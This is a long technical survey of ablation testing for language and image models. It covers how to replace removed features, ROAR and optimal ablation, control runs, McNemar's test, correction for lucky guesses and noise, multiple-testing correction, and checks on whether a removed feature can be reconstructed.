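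They trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words, using the same words for every method so that differences in accuracy would reflect how the words were replaced. Attention masks and mask tokens reduced accuracy the least. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 points for BERT and 5.48 for RoBERTa. On SST-2, the margins were up to 2.42 and 4.72 points. With BERT on SST-2, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens. Marginalising was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

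The last result is surprising, because marginalising produces the most natural text of the five. A likely explanation is that the replacement words are also evidence about the label. If the missing word in a review was "brilliant", the language model may well fill in "dull", which is evidence of a negative review.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose showing the model ablated inputs during training. They added to each training batch a second copy of every item, with the same label but only 5–50% of its words. BERT models trained this way on SNLI were up to 22.9 points more accurate on ablated inputs, and the choice of replacement hardly mattered any more. The largest reported difference was 2.23 points, between attention masks and zero vectors with 80% of the words removed. Accuracy on normal inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

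Covert and colleagues describe the same idea as introducing missingness during training, which teaches a model to treat a zero as "missing" rather than as the number zero. Its advantage over ROAR is that the model tested can be the one people will use, but the developer has to plan for it. Someone testing a finished model can at best choose a kind of absence that its training probably included. For instance, a model that often answers questions without pictures has probably seen text alone far more often than text with a black rectangle.

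### Missing and misleading information

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) divide the harm done by a replacement value into *deletion*, the loss of the original value's information about the input, and *spoofing*, the effect of the information the replacement supplies instead. The replacement may make the model treat the input as if it were a different one, or it may be inconsistent with the rest of the input and put the model in a state that never arose in training.

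Suppose a model receives an X-ray together with a doctor's note about a broken wrist, and a tester replaces the X-ray with another patient's. This removes the information in the original X-ray, which is deletion. It can also add misleading information, which is spoofing. An X-ray of a healthy wrist is evidence against the fracture, and an X-ray of a knee contradicts the note. An ablation is supposed to measure only the effect of the deletion.

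Li and Janson reduce spoofing by searching for the most harmless replacement. Write $M(X)$ for the model's normal output on input $X$, $M(X,a)$ for its output when the ablated part always has the value $a$, and $L$ for the difference between the two outputs. Their *optimal ablation* uses the constant

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}\big[L\big(M(X,a),\,M(X)\big)\big].$$

Replacing a feature with a constant deletes it completely, because a constant contains no information about the particular input. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less harm on average than the best constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and does at least as much harm on average as the best one in the mixture. So if another such method causes a larger loss, the excess is due entirely to spoofing.

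Li and Janson ablated internal components of GPT-2-small, a 2019 language model, while it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, optimal ablation caused only 11.1% of the loss caused by setting the component to zero, 33.0% of the loss from using its mean, and 17.7% of the loss from using its value on another input. About two thirds of the typical effect of mean ablation, and nearly nine tenths of the effect of zero ablation, therefore came from misleading the model. The distinction between removing information and misleading the model also applies to test inputs, but the percentages may not, because they come from components inside one small network.

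Optimal ablation measures how well a model could do without a feature, rather than whether the model uses it. Model B depends on the feature, but its accuracy stays at 100% when the feature is replaced with the least harmful constant.

### Training on the ablated text

For three of their ablations, Sugawara and colleagues also trained a new BERT-large model on text altered in the same way. The table shows the share of the original score that each version kept, averaged over the ten reading datasets.

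| Ablation | Trained on normal text | Trained on ablated text |
|---|---|---|
| Content words only | 89.2% | 92.5% |
| All words in the passage shuffled | 61.6% | 80.1% |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 78.5% | 91.8% |

Some datasets show much larger changes than the averages. On CoQA, a dataset of conversations about a passage, BERT-large had an F1 score of 77.4. With only content words in the passage, the original model scored 60.9, a relative loss of 21.3%, and the retrained model scored 71.0, a loss of 8.3%. More than half of the original model's loss therefore came from its unfamiliarity with text that lacked function words.

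SQuAD v2.0 adds questions that the passage does not answer. They make up about half of the total, and the correct response to them is "no answer". The original model's score fell from 81.9 to 52.4 when all the words of the passage were shuffled. A model that always responds "no answer" gets 50.1, so shuffling may have made BERT-large give that response more often. After retraining, the score was 80.6. Read alone, the two results would lead to opposite conclusions about how much this dataset depends on word order.

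On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on more than one article, shuffling the words within each sentence lowered F1 from 63.6 to 43.1, but the retrained model scored 66.8, above the original. The gain may have come from how Sugawara and colleagues shuffled the words, since losing the word order cannot itself have given the model more information about the answer. To keep the correct answer intact, they cut each sentence into segments as long as the answer and shuffled the segments. If the answer had three words, the whole passage was in three-word segments, and a model trained on such passages could learn to detect where the segments began and ended. It could then infer the answer's length, which helps because F1 gives credit for overlapping words. This is a guess, and ordinary variation between training runs could also explain a gain of three points.

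Retraining lowered accuracy on RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese school students. Accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.4% with content words only, and from 59.7% to 59.2% with words shuffled within sentences. Sugawara and colleagues report that these two training runs did not converge in the number of passes they had allowed. Without the scores from before retraining, a tester could easily have mistaken the failed runs for evidence that RACE depends more on function words and word order than it does.

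A retrained model's score is a lower limit on what a solver can do with the remaining input. This causes no difficulty for the claim that items require a feature, because a tester can count an item as solvable without the feature if either the original or the retrained model solves it from the remaining input.

### What retraining leaves open

As Model C showed, retraining reveals little about the original model. Burk and colleagues distinguish three things that a removal test can be about: one fitted model, the learning procedure that produced it, and the process that generates the data. Comparing a model with a retrained one reveals something about the learning procedure. It also reveals something about the data-generating process, but only if the procedure can find nearly all the predictive information in the data.

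Whether an ablation tests the fitted model or a retrained one can change the conclusion, even on simple data. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict daily bike rentals from the weather and the calendar. Shuffling a feature and retraining without it both placed temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records among the six most important features, but in a different order. Both rankings can be correct, because shuffling tests how much the fitted forest relies on a feature, while retraining tests whether a new forest can make up for its absence using the other features.

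Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different model from the original. They argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original model found the removed pixels informative, but if accuracy doesn't drop, other pixels may just have held the same information. To detect such redundancy, they removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels in turn and looked for a sudden drop in accuracy once no remaining pixels held the information.

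Removing a feature can also leave new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a tester cuts every bird out of its photograph along the outline, a model retrained on those photographs can learn to recognise the bird-shaped holes. The original model could not have learned this, because it was never trained on such holes.

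*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) examines a further source of leftover information to explain a result from the original ROAR experiments. In those experiments, removing the pixels that three well-known methods ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels did, and often less. This result suggested that either the methods were useless or the test was misleading.

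Such methods give each pixel a positive score if it supports the model's answer and a negative score if it counts against it. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so those with strongly negative scores stay. But a negative pixel may lie on the object. For example, part of a kite can be better evidence for another class that shares its appearance, so it lowers the probability of "kite" and gets a negative score. Once ROAR has removed the positive pixels from every image, the negative ones become the best remaining evidence for "kite", and the retrained model learns to use them. Cai and colleagues call this the sign issue.

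In their kite example they again removed 90% of the pixels, this time in order of absolute score. After retraining, accuracy fell to 6% below that of random removal, as expected if the scores identified the relevant pixels. Redundant information remained, because a model may ignore an informative pixel when a neighbour carries the same information. A new model can then use that pixel instead.

Cai and colleagues therefore recommend the reverse test, which keeps the highest-scoring pixels and removes the rest. They also recommend adjusting only the model's last layer, which turns its internal representation into a choice between classes. Because the earlier layers don't change, the result is more closely tied to the original model. Using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes also cuts the computing time to about a hundredth.

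This is a reasonable compromise for a tester who can train part of the model, but the evidence that it gives the right answers is less secure. Cai and colleagues judged their tests partly by whether integrated gradients, the method with the best theoretical support, performed best. It did on three small image datasets, but on SwinT, a larger and more modern network, it did hardly better than chance. They attributed this to integrated gradients, but the test could also be at fault.

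### Control runs

Every method of removal has side effects, so a tester needs to estimate how large they are. The most useful control is to remove something irrelevant in the same way. To test whether a model needs a 40-word paragraph, for example, the tester also removes a paragraph of the same length that is irrelevant to the question, from a similar place in the document. Suppose accuracy is 80% on the full inputs, 72% without the irrelevant paragraph and 60% without the relevant one. Then about 8 of the 20 points lost may come from removing any paragraph, which leaves 12 that depend on the relevant one. The subtraction assumes that the side effects are about equal, so the two removals must be as alike as possible.

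Removing the same amount of each input is not enough to make two ablations comparable. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed parts of photographs of 200 bird species and retrained a classifier each time. The removed pixels were either scattered at random or formed one random rectangle of the same total area, and neither choice used any knowledge of the model.

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
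|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

When scattered pixels are removed, almost every missing pixel still has an intact neighbour, but a removed rectangle can cover a whole object. Using scattered pixels as the control for a removed object would therefore greatly overstate the object's importance. Song and colleagues found the same bias in ROAR. Blurring an importance map adds no information about the model, but it turns scattered dots into connected patches. In 76 of 81 comparisons, blurring lowered the retrained accuracy and so improved the ROAR score.

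As a second control, the tester runs the whole procedure without removing anything. If the ablation crops, resizes and re-saves an image, the tester does the same to the original image. Any resulting drop in accuracy is due to the processing.

It also helps to repeat the ablation with several replacements, such as a grey image, an unrelated photograph and no image at all. If the drops differ widely, the replacements themselves cause part of the larger drops. By Li and Janson's argument, the smallest drop is then the best estimate of how much accuracy the model lost because the information was missing, provided every replacement removed the feature completely.

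Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, suggest further checks for tabular data. They train one model on shuffled labels, so that it cannot learn anything useful, and treat its score as a floor. If a model scores below that floor after ablation, they suspect that the altered inputs are unfamiliar to it, because losing information alone should not make a model do worse than one that learned nothing. They also add four columns of random numbers before training, so that some features are known to be irrelevant, and compare each planned order of removing features with a random order.

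Many models represent a category such as marital status as several columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Replacing one column at a time can produce a person who is both married and divorced, or who has no marital status. As a last precaution, Hameed and colleagues therefore treat the columns as one feature and always replace it with a category that exists. In their plots, this made accuracy fall more smoothly as they removed more features.

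## Comparing results item by item, with chance and noise taken out

Suppose a test has 200 questions with four options each. A model gets 160 right with the full input and 140 right after an ablation, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. The model may have lost 35 items and gained 15:

| | Right after ablation | Wrong after ablation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with full input | 125 surviving | 35 lost | 160 |
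| Wrong with full input | 15 gained | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Or it may have lost 20 and gained none:

| | Right after ablation | Wrong after ablation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with full input | 140 surviving | 20 lost | 160 |
| Wrong with full input | 0 gained | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The average drop is the same, but in the 35–15 result fewer items stay correct after the ablation, and 15 items become correct. A clean ablation adds no information about the answer, so those 15 gains need another explanation. The model may have guessed, its answers may vary from run to run, its default answer may have changed, or the removed feature may have been misleading it.

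McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, checks whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. It uses only the items whose result changed. If the ablation makes no difference to accuracy, each of these items is as likely to be a loss as a gain. With $b$ lost items and $c$ gained items, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

Values above 3.84 occur less than 5% of the time by chance. The 35–15 result gives $20^2/50 = 8$, and a value at least that large has a probability of about 0.005 by chance. The 20–0 result gives $20^2/20 = 20$, with a probability below 0.00001. When few items change, the exact coin-flip probability is a better measure, and for 20 losses in 20 changes it is $2/2^{20}$, about 2 in a million.

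A test that ignores the pairing and compares 160 out of 200 with 140 out of 200 gives a probability of about 0.02 in both cases. This understates the evidence, especially for the 20–0 result.

McNemar's test doesn't show why the results on individual items changed, and a low statistic doesn't mean that the ablation had no effect. If 50 items on a 200-item test go from right to wrong and another 50 go from wrong to right, the statistic is zero even though half of the results changed.

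### Lucky guesses

Some of the right answers after an ablation are guesses. If a model guesses evenly among $k$ options whenever it can't solve an item, then for every $k-1$ wrong guesses there is about one lucky one. With $R$ right answers and $W$ wrong ones, the estimated number of solved items is

$$R-\frac{W}{k-1}.$$

After the ablation this gives $140 - 60/3 = 120$ solved items. Guessing on the other 80 would be expected to add 20 right answers, for a total of 140. With the full input, the estimate is about 147 solved items. The corrected drop is therefore about 27 items rather than 20, because lucky guesses offset part of the loss.

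The gained items help check whether the model guesses after the ablation. It got 40 items wrong with the full input. If it still couldn't solve them and guessed afresh, it should have got about 10 of them right. Fifteen gains are a little more than that. But the chance of no gains would be $(3/4)^{40}$, or about 1 in 100,000, so in the 20–0 result the model was probably repeating its earlier wrong answers. The estimate of 20 lucky guesses is then too high. If the model guessed only on items it could no longer solve, 20 losses imply about $20/3 \approx 7$ items it still got right by luck.

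The correction estimates how many survivors were lucky, but not which ones. To find out, a tester can repeat the ablated test with the answer options in a new order each time. Without the reordering, a model that always gives the same output for the same input would repeat its guesses. Of 80 items that the model guesses on, it will get about 20 right on the first run, 5 on both of the first two, and 1 on all three. If the model keeps choosing the correct option wherever it appears, the wording of the options probably contains a cue, and the item can be solved without the feature.

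Guessing is a bigger problem when a tester pools several models. The 46% figure mentioned earlier, which Ahmed and colleagues reported in October 2026, comes from an audit of 4,751 questions. The audit flagged a question if at least one of five models got it right without the image. With $m$ models that guess independently, the chance of flagging a question is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^m,$$

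which is 96.9% for five models and two options.

| Format | Questions | Flagged | Flagged by guessing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 2,280 | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| Yes or no | 536 | 86.2% | 96.9% |
| Other open-ended | 1,935 | 17.5% | No chance level |

The models scored below chance, partly because they often declined to answer or returned nothing. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the multiple-choice and yes/no counts are therefore not very informative. Those two formats account for about 1,850 of the 2,190 flagged questions, so the overall figure of 46% is weak evidence that so many questions can be answered from their wording. The roughly 340 open-ended questions are better evidence, because a model can rarely guess a free-form answer. For the other two formats, comparing each model's average accuracy with chance is more informative.

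### A changed default answer

An average can also move because the model starts giving the same answer to almost everything. SQuAD v2.0, the reading test in which about half the questions have no answer in the passage, shows this very clearly. Sugawara and colleagues scored its 5,928 answerable and 5,945 unanswerable questions separately:

| Passage | Answerable | Unanswerable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
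| Unaltered | 82.6 | 79.9 | 81.9 |
| Function words only | 0.4 | 99.6 | 50.1 |
| All words shuffled | 9.1 | 95.5 | 52.4 |
| All words shuffled, model retrained | 63.6 | 97.1 | 80.6 |

(The overall score is the best that the model could reach by adjusting how readily it responds "no answer", so it is not an exact average of the other two.)

With only function words left, BERT-large responded "no answer" to nearly every question. It had lost almost all of its ability to find answers, but its overall score of 50.1 makes it look as if it kept more than half of its ability. Counting the questions it got right both before and after the ablation is just as misleading. The model got 79.9% of the unanswerable questions right before the ablation and missed only 0.4% afterwards, so it got at least 79.5% right both times. More than 4,700 questions therefore seem to be solvable without content words,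 but a program that always responded "no answer" without reading the passage would get them all right too.

The breakdown also explains why retraining on shuffled words seemed to restore almost the whole score. The score on answerable questions was still 19 points below the original, but a 17-point rise on unanswerable ones offset most of that loss.

A tester can detect such a shift by counting how often the model gives each answer (each letter, on a multiple-choice test) before and after the ablation, and by reporting accuracy separately for each correct answer. If a model chose B for 55 of 200 items with the full input and for 150 after the ablation, many of the items it still gets right will be those where B happens to be correct.

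Empty responses need to be counted separately from wrong answers. In the audit by Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 78.9% of the questions without the image and for 38.4% with it. If these responses were scored as wrong, the drop in accuracy would reflect how often the model returned nothing as well as how much the image helped. Ahmed and colleagues compared only questions with usable responses in both runs, which left just 805 for GPT-5.5.

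### Repeated runs

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model may answer the same question differently in two runs. Suppose it has an even chance of getting each of 40 of the 200 items right and always gives the same result on the rest. Even without an ablation, about 10 items will then change from right to wrong between two runs, and about 10 from wrong to right.

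The average score can hide changes in individual answers. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) examines language models that produce text by gradually filling in masked words. Changing only the random seed altered about 12% of one model's answers on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but moved its mean accuracy by only 0.16 points. PIQA questions have two options, so every changed answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, changing the seed had no effect on the same model, so one can't assume that noise measured on one test applies to another.

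Average scores are often stable from run to run. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, gives the results of three runs on each benchmark, and almost 90% of the scores varied by less than 1 point. The largest standard deviation was 4.2 points, on a benchmark with only 100 questions. Ratings from programming contests can be much noisier. In *When Elo Lies* (2026), MiniMax-M2 attempted the same contest problems three times and earned ratings of 1832, 1503 and 1483 because it solved different problems each time.

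The simplest precaution is to run the full input twice and build the same two-by-two table for those two runs. If the table shows 12 losses and 12 gains, noise could account for most of the 15 gains in the 35–15 result and about a third of the 35 losses, so a single lost item would be very weak evidence that removing the feature caused the loss.

With more runs, the tester can score each item by the share of runs in which the model gets it right. An item that falls from 10 right answers in 10 runs to 2 in 10 has clearly changed, but a fall from 6 to 5 could easily be noise. If the ablation is random, as with shuffled words, each run should use a new shuffle. Sugawara and colleagues averaged their shuffling results over five shuffles. Runs on the same item are not independent, so the tester should average them before comparing items, which turns ten runs on 200 items into 200 scores.

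Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from repeated answers from the noise due to the choice of questions. If $A$ is the model's score on question $x$ in a run with random seed $\epsilon$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A]=\operatorname{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big].$$

The left side is the total variance. The term $\operatorname{Var}_x[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]]$ is *data noise*, which arises because some questions are harder than others, so a different set would have given a different average. The term $\mathbb{E}_x[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]]$ is *prediction noise*, the variation between answers to the same question. Repeated runs reduce only prediction noise.

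Which noise matters depends on the claim. Only prediction noise matters for whether these 200 items can be solved without the feature. Data noise also matters for whether the feature carries extra information about questions of this kind, because that claim covers questions outside the test.

Wang shows that on the 164 problems of HumanEval, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points to reach the usual 5% significance threshold if the tester treats their results as independent. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to about 8 points, and also averaging repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. These figures are for pairs of different models. An ablation compares a model with itself, so the two sets of results may be even more similar, in which case comparing problem by problem helps more.

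*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) analyses 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. If the only limit is how many answers can be generated, running each of many problems once gives the most precise average. But problems with reliable answers take a lot of work to write, and a tester with a fixed set of problems can only add runs. Repeated runs are also the only way to tell which individual problems are unstable.

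Relying on a single run can reverse a comparison. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which measures how much reasoning results vary, reports that the best model beat its closest competitor in only 88% of head-to-head runs.

### Testing many features at once

Suppose a tester removes ten features in turn and calls a drop real when chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If none of the features matters and the tests are independent, the tester has up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Sugawara and colleagues ran 12 ablations on each of ten datasets. Testing all 120 results this way would produce about six false alarms on average if none of the effects were real.

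*SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem in a system that looks for DNA and RNA sequence features that predict a biological outcome. The system reduces each model to its ten most important features. It then removes one feature, refits the model on the other nine, and compares the two models on sequences it set aside at the start.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the system makes a paired comparison of the models' log loss on each sequence, which is higher the less probability a model gives to the correct answer. Log loss can detect effects that accuracy misses, as when the banana pictures changed the probability of "yellow" without changing the best guess. The system tests only for an increase in loss. If removing the feature makes no difference, each sequence's change in loss is about as likely to be positive as negative, so one can flip the signs at random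 many times and see how often the average change is at least as large as the real one. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, this amounts to the exact binomial version of McNemar's test.

Holm's method then corrects for the number of features. It sorts the ten probabilities and compares the smallest with $0.05/10$, the next with $0.05/9$, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. If the three smallest are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.02, the limits are 0.005, 0.0056 and 0.00625. Only the features with 0.001 and 0.004 count as significant, although 0.02 would have been significant on its own. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent.

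Removing features one at a time would still miss redundant ones, so SeqMaestro also removes groups of correlated features together. It groups features if every pair in the group has a rank correlation of at least 0.8 in absolute value. One of its models predicts whether the protein PTBP1 makes cells include or skip a segment of RNA. Five of the model's ten features measure the share of the letters C and U before that segment, over stretches from 100 letters down to 30. Removing one of the five leaves four similar measurements, so the loss may hardly change even if the model depends heavily on that region.

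As a further control, Saveliev and colleagues shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure; this should find no significant features. Because the model is refitted each time a feature is removed, the removal test measures whether that feature adds information to the other nine, although they call it a test of "necessity".

### Patterns among the items

Testers often count the lost items and also look for what those items have in common. To check such a pattern, they need a null model, which shows what the results would look like if the pattern did not exist. Shuffling all the results at random is usually too crude, because hard items differ from easy ones in many ways, and a model may answer some items from the question alone.

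Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, built a null model that accounts for both problems. They gave 960 two-option questions about images to people and to 20 models. In one condition, people saw the image for 80 milliseconds before they read the question. In another, they read the question first and searched the image for as long as they liked. To compare each model's errors with those of the two groups, Kang and colleagues used an index that is positive when the model's errors are more like those of the people who searched.

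To build the null model, they:

1. Ran every model again without the images.
2. Sorted the items by how difficult people found them, and by whether the model was wrong, tied or right without the image. A tie could occur because each model answered several versions of the prompt.
3. Shuffled the model's original right and wrong results among the items within each group, and calculated the index again.
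4. Repeated the shuffle 1,000 times to find the range that contained 95% of the results.

Shuffling preserves the model's accuracy, the difficulty of the items and the answers the model can get from the question alone, but removes any finer match with human errors. Of the 14 models that read the image and question together, seven had an index above the range, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. When Kang and colleagues allowed only for difficulty, the number was nine.

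A positive score on this index suggests that a model's errors resemble those of people who searched only if it is above the range expected under the null model. GPT-6 Luna scored +0.070, at the top of its null range of −0.08 to +0.07, so difficulty and answers from the question alone could explain its score. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored +0.189, well above its null range of −0.07 to +0.10.

The groups in step 2 only partly control for items the models can answer from the question alone. Without the images, the models got 49–60% right, and guessing would get 50%, so most of their right answers were probably luck.

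The same method works for lost items. Suppose 12 of the 35 lost items are questions about dates, but only a fifth of the 160 items that the model first got right are about dates, so the expected number is 7. The tester can group the 160 items by difficulty and correct answer, repeatedly shuffle the labels "lost" and "surviving" within each group, and count the date questions among the lost items after each shuffle. If the count is often 12 or more, date questions may simply be harder, or their correct answers may be ones that the model gives less often after the ablation.

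## Testing whether the removed feature can be reconstructed

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered 96.3% of the questions in RACE, a collection of English exams, with the passage and 67.4% without it. Guessing explains only part of the 67.4%, because correcting for guesses among four options still leaves about 57%. Cues in the wording of the options may explain some of the remaining correct answers, but the model may also have inferred what the passage said and used that to answer.

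A missing feature can come back from three sources. Suppose a tester deletes the year 1858 from the passage about Lourdes. The question still contains the year, so any reader can put it back from the rest of the input. If the tester deletes the year from the question too, a solver that knows the history of Lourdes can supply it from general knowledge. And a model that met this very item in training may remember the original text, since SQuAD has been public since 2016. The conclusion about the item depends on the source:

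| Source | What a surviving item shows | How to isolate the source |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the input | Any capable solver can do without the feature | Change names and facts to invented ones, so that knowledge and memory cannot help |
| General knowledge | Solvers that have this knowledge can do without the feature, but others may need it | Give the solver the topic without the rest of the item |
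| Memory of the item | Nothing about the item, only that this model has probably seen it | Use items written after the model's training ended |

### Filling in the missing feature

To measure whether a feature is reconstructable, a tester can have a solver fill it in:

1. Give the solver the ablated input, without the correct answer, and ask it to write out the missing feature.
2. Score how well each filling matches the original.
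3. Put the filling into the gap and have the model answer the completed item.
4. Repeat step 3 with a random filling, such as the same feature taken from another item.

Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 items right with the full input, 120 after the ablation, and 150 with the solver's fillings. The share of the loss that the fillings undo is

$$\frac{A_{\text{filled}}-A_{\text{ablated}}}{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{ablated}}}=\frac{150-120}{160-120}=75\%.$$

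The solver fills the gap using only the ablated input and its own knowledge, so the filling gives it no new information. Accuracy can still rise, because writing the feature out may lead a model to use knowledge it would otherwise leave unused, and because a completed input looks more like the training data than an input with a gap. The random filling helps to separate these explanations. If the model also gets 150 items right with random fillings, it gained only from seeing a complete input. If it gets 120, the content of the solver's fillings mattered.

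A random filling can also mislead the model. If the score with random fillings is 100, the 50-item difference between the two kinds of filling overstates the value of the reconstruction, because the wrong fillings probably spoiled some items that the model could answer with the gap left empty. Comparing with 120, the score with the gap left empty, avoids this problem, though any harm from the gap itself then counts as a benefit of filling it.

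The match score needs a baseline too, since a random guess at a yes-or-no feature is right half the time. For text, requiring an exact match is often too strict. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, point out that the words of a scrambled sentence often have several valid orders, so they built their test from fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which have only one accepted order. For longer text, a person or another model has to judge whether the reconstruction means the same as the original. Fluency doesn't show that a reconstruction is correct, because a model can describe a picture in detail even when it was given no picture.

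### Word order and scrambled letters

Two older studies illustrate the procedure, although their models are long out of date. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) used the language model GPT-2 to put shuffled words back in order. Their search starts from a random order, cuts the sentence into pieces and rearranges them. It keeps the new order if GPT-2 gives it a higher probability, and it stops after 128 steps without an improvement.

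They then tested BERT models, trained on normal text, on sentences in the original order, in random order and in the recovered order. Random order is both the ablation and the random filling here. The last column of this table applies the formula above to their accuracies:

| Task | Original | Random | Recovered | Loss undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 83.7% | 65.5% | 79.4% | 76% |
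| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 90.7% | 74.8% | 86.4% | 73% |
| RTE (a smaller test like MNLI) | 64.8% | 56.5% | 64.8% | 100% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 83.6% | 73.1% | 81.0% | 75% |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 91.9% | 80.7% | 86.0% | 47% |

GPT-2 received only the words, so most of the loss on the first four tasks cannot have come from missing information. BERT performed badly mainly because it had never been trained to process shuffled text. The smaller recovery on SST-2 may be due to phrases such as "good, not bad" and "bad, not good", which contain the same words but express opposite opinions.

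Recovery was harder for longer text. On Wikipedia sentences without punctuation, BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for shared sequences of words, fell from 77.4 for sentences of 5–9 words to 31.4 for sentences of 40–49 words. A recovered sentence can also be fluent but wrong. The search turned "Mao Zedong's philosophical essay furthered Marx and Lenin's thesis", the start of one original sentence, into "Marx and Lenin's philosophical essay suggested and furthered Mao Zedong's thesis". A model could still classify such a sentence correctly if the task depended only on its topic, so the tester needs the match score as well as the accuracy.

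In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters within words, so that "Jon Rahm" became "oJn amRh". They took 418 sentences from news quizzes published between March and August 2023 to limit how much GPT-4 could rely on memory. When GPT-4 tried to restore the sentences, it reduced their edit distance from the originals (the number of single-letter changes separating them) by 95%.

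They also asked 346 multiple-choice questions about the scrambled text. Some of these a model could answer without reading the text at all, so Cao and colleagues measured a floor by replacing the letters with random ones. Their score is the share of the accuracy above this floor that a model keeps:

$$\frac{A_{\text{scrambled}}-A_{\text{random letters}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{random letters}}}.$$

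Suppose a model's accuracy is 90% with the original text, 85% with scrambled text and 50% with random letters. The original text adds 40 points over random letters, and the model keeps 35 of them, or 87.5%, when the text is scrambled. Dividing 85 by 90 gives 94%, but that figure includes answers the model could get right without the text. By the stricter measure, GPT-4 kept 87.8% of the gain.

Other models recovered much less from the same text. On a set of mathematical word problems, scrambling every word of the question lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 66.9% to 64.2%, but GPT-3.5-turbo's from 52.8% to 29.9%. Both models had the same information in the scrambled questions, so a model's failure to reconstruct a feature doesn't prove that the feature is unrecoverable, just as a wrong answer doesn't prove that an item requires the feature.

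*Word Form Matters* (2025) looks for the recovery inside the model by comparing the model's internal representation of a scrambled word with its representation of the original. The two end up almost the same when the scrambling is light, but match only partly when it is heavy.

### Inferring a question from its answer options

A reader can usually restore word order from grammar, but it is much less obvious that anyone could recover a whole question from its four answer options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) examined whether language models do this in *Artifacts or Abduction*. They tested four open models, the largest being LLaMA-2 70B, on ARC (school science), MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the best continuation of a text).

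They first gave the models only the options. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models were clearly more accurate than a baseline that always chooses the most common correct letter. LLaMA-2 reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 points above the baseline.

Three prompts tested for memorisation by giving the models the question but no way to tell the options apart. One repeated the correct answer four times, one left all four options blank, and one omitted the options. The models had to name the correct letter, which they could do reliably only if they had seen the item before. Only one result beat the baseline, and only barely, so the models had probably not memorised which letter goes with which question. But a model might instead have memorised which of the four options is correct, wherever it appears in the list. It could then succeed with the options alone and still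 fail all three memory prompts.

Next, Balepur and colleagues showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they were getting some information by comparing the options. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better when they saw one option at a time.

They then applied the fill-in procedure by having the model write a question that would fit the four options and then answer it in a second step. For the random filling, they gave the model a question from an unrelated item. The model did better with its own question than with the random one in 11 of 12 cases. A random question may mislead the model, so part of this advantage could come from the control lowering accuracy. On ARC and MMLU, inferring a question first gave about the same accuracy as answering from the options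 directly.

Two methods can have equal accuracy and succeed on different items. Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which both methods are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their successes were unrelated. Kappa averaged 0.32. If each method got half the items right, $p_e$ would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.32 would mean they agreed on 66% of the items. Question inference can therefore explain only some of the answers the models gave from the options alone.

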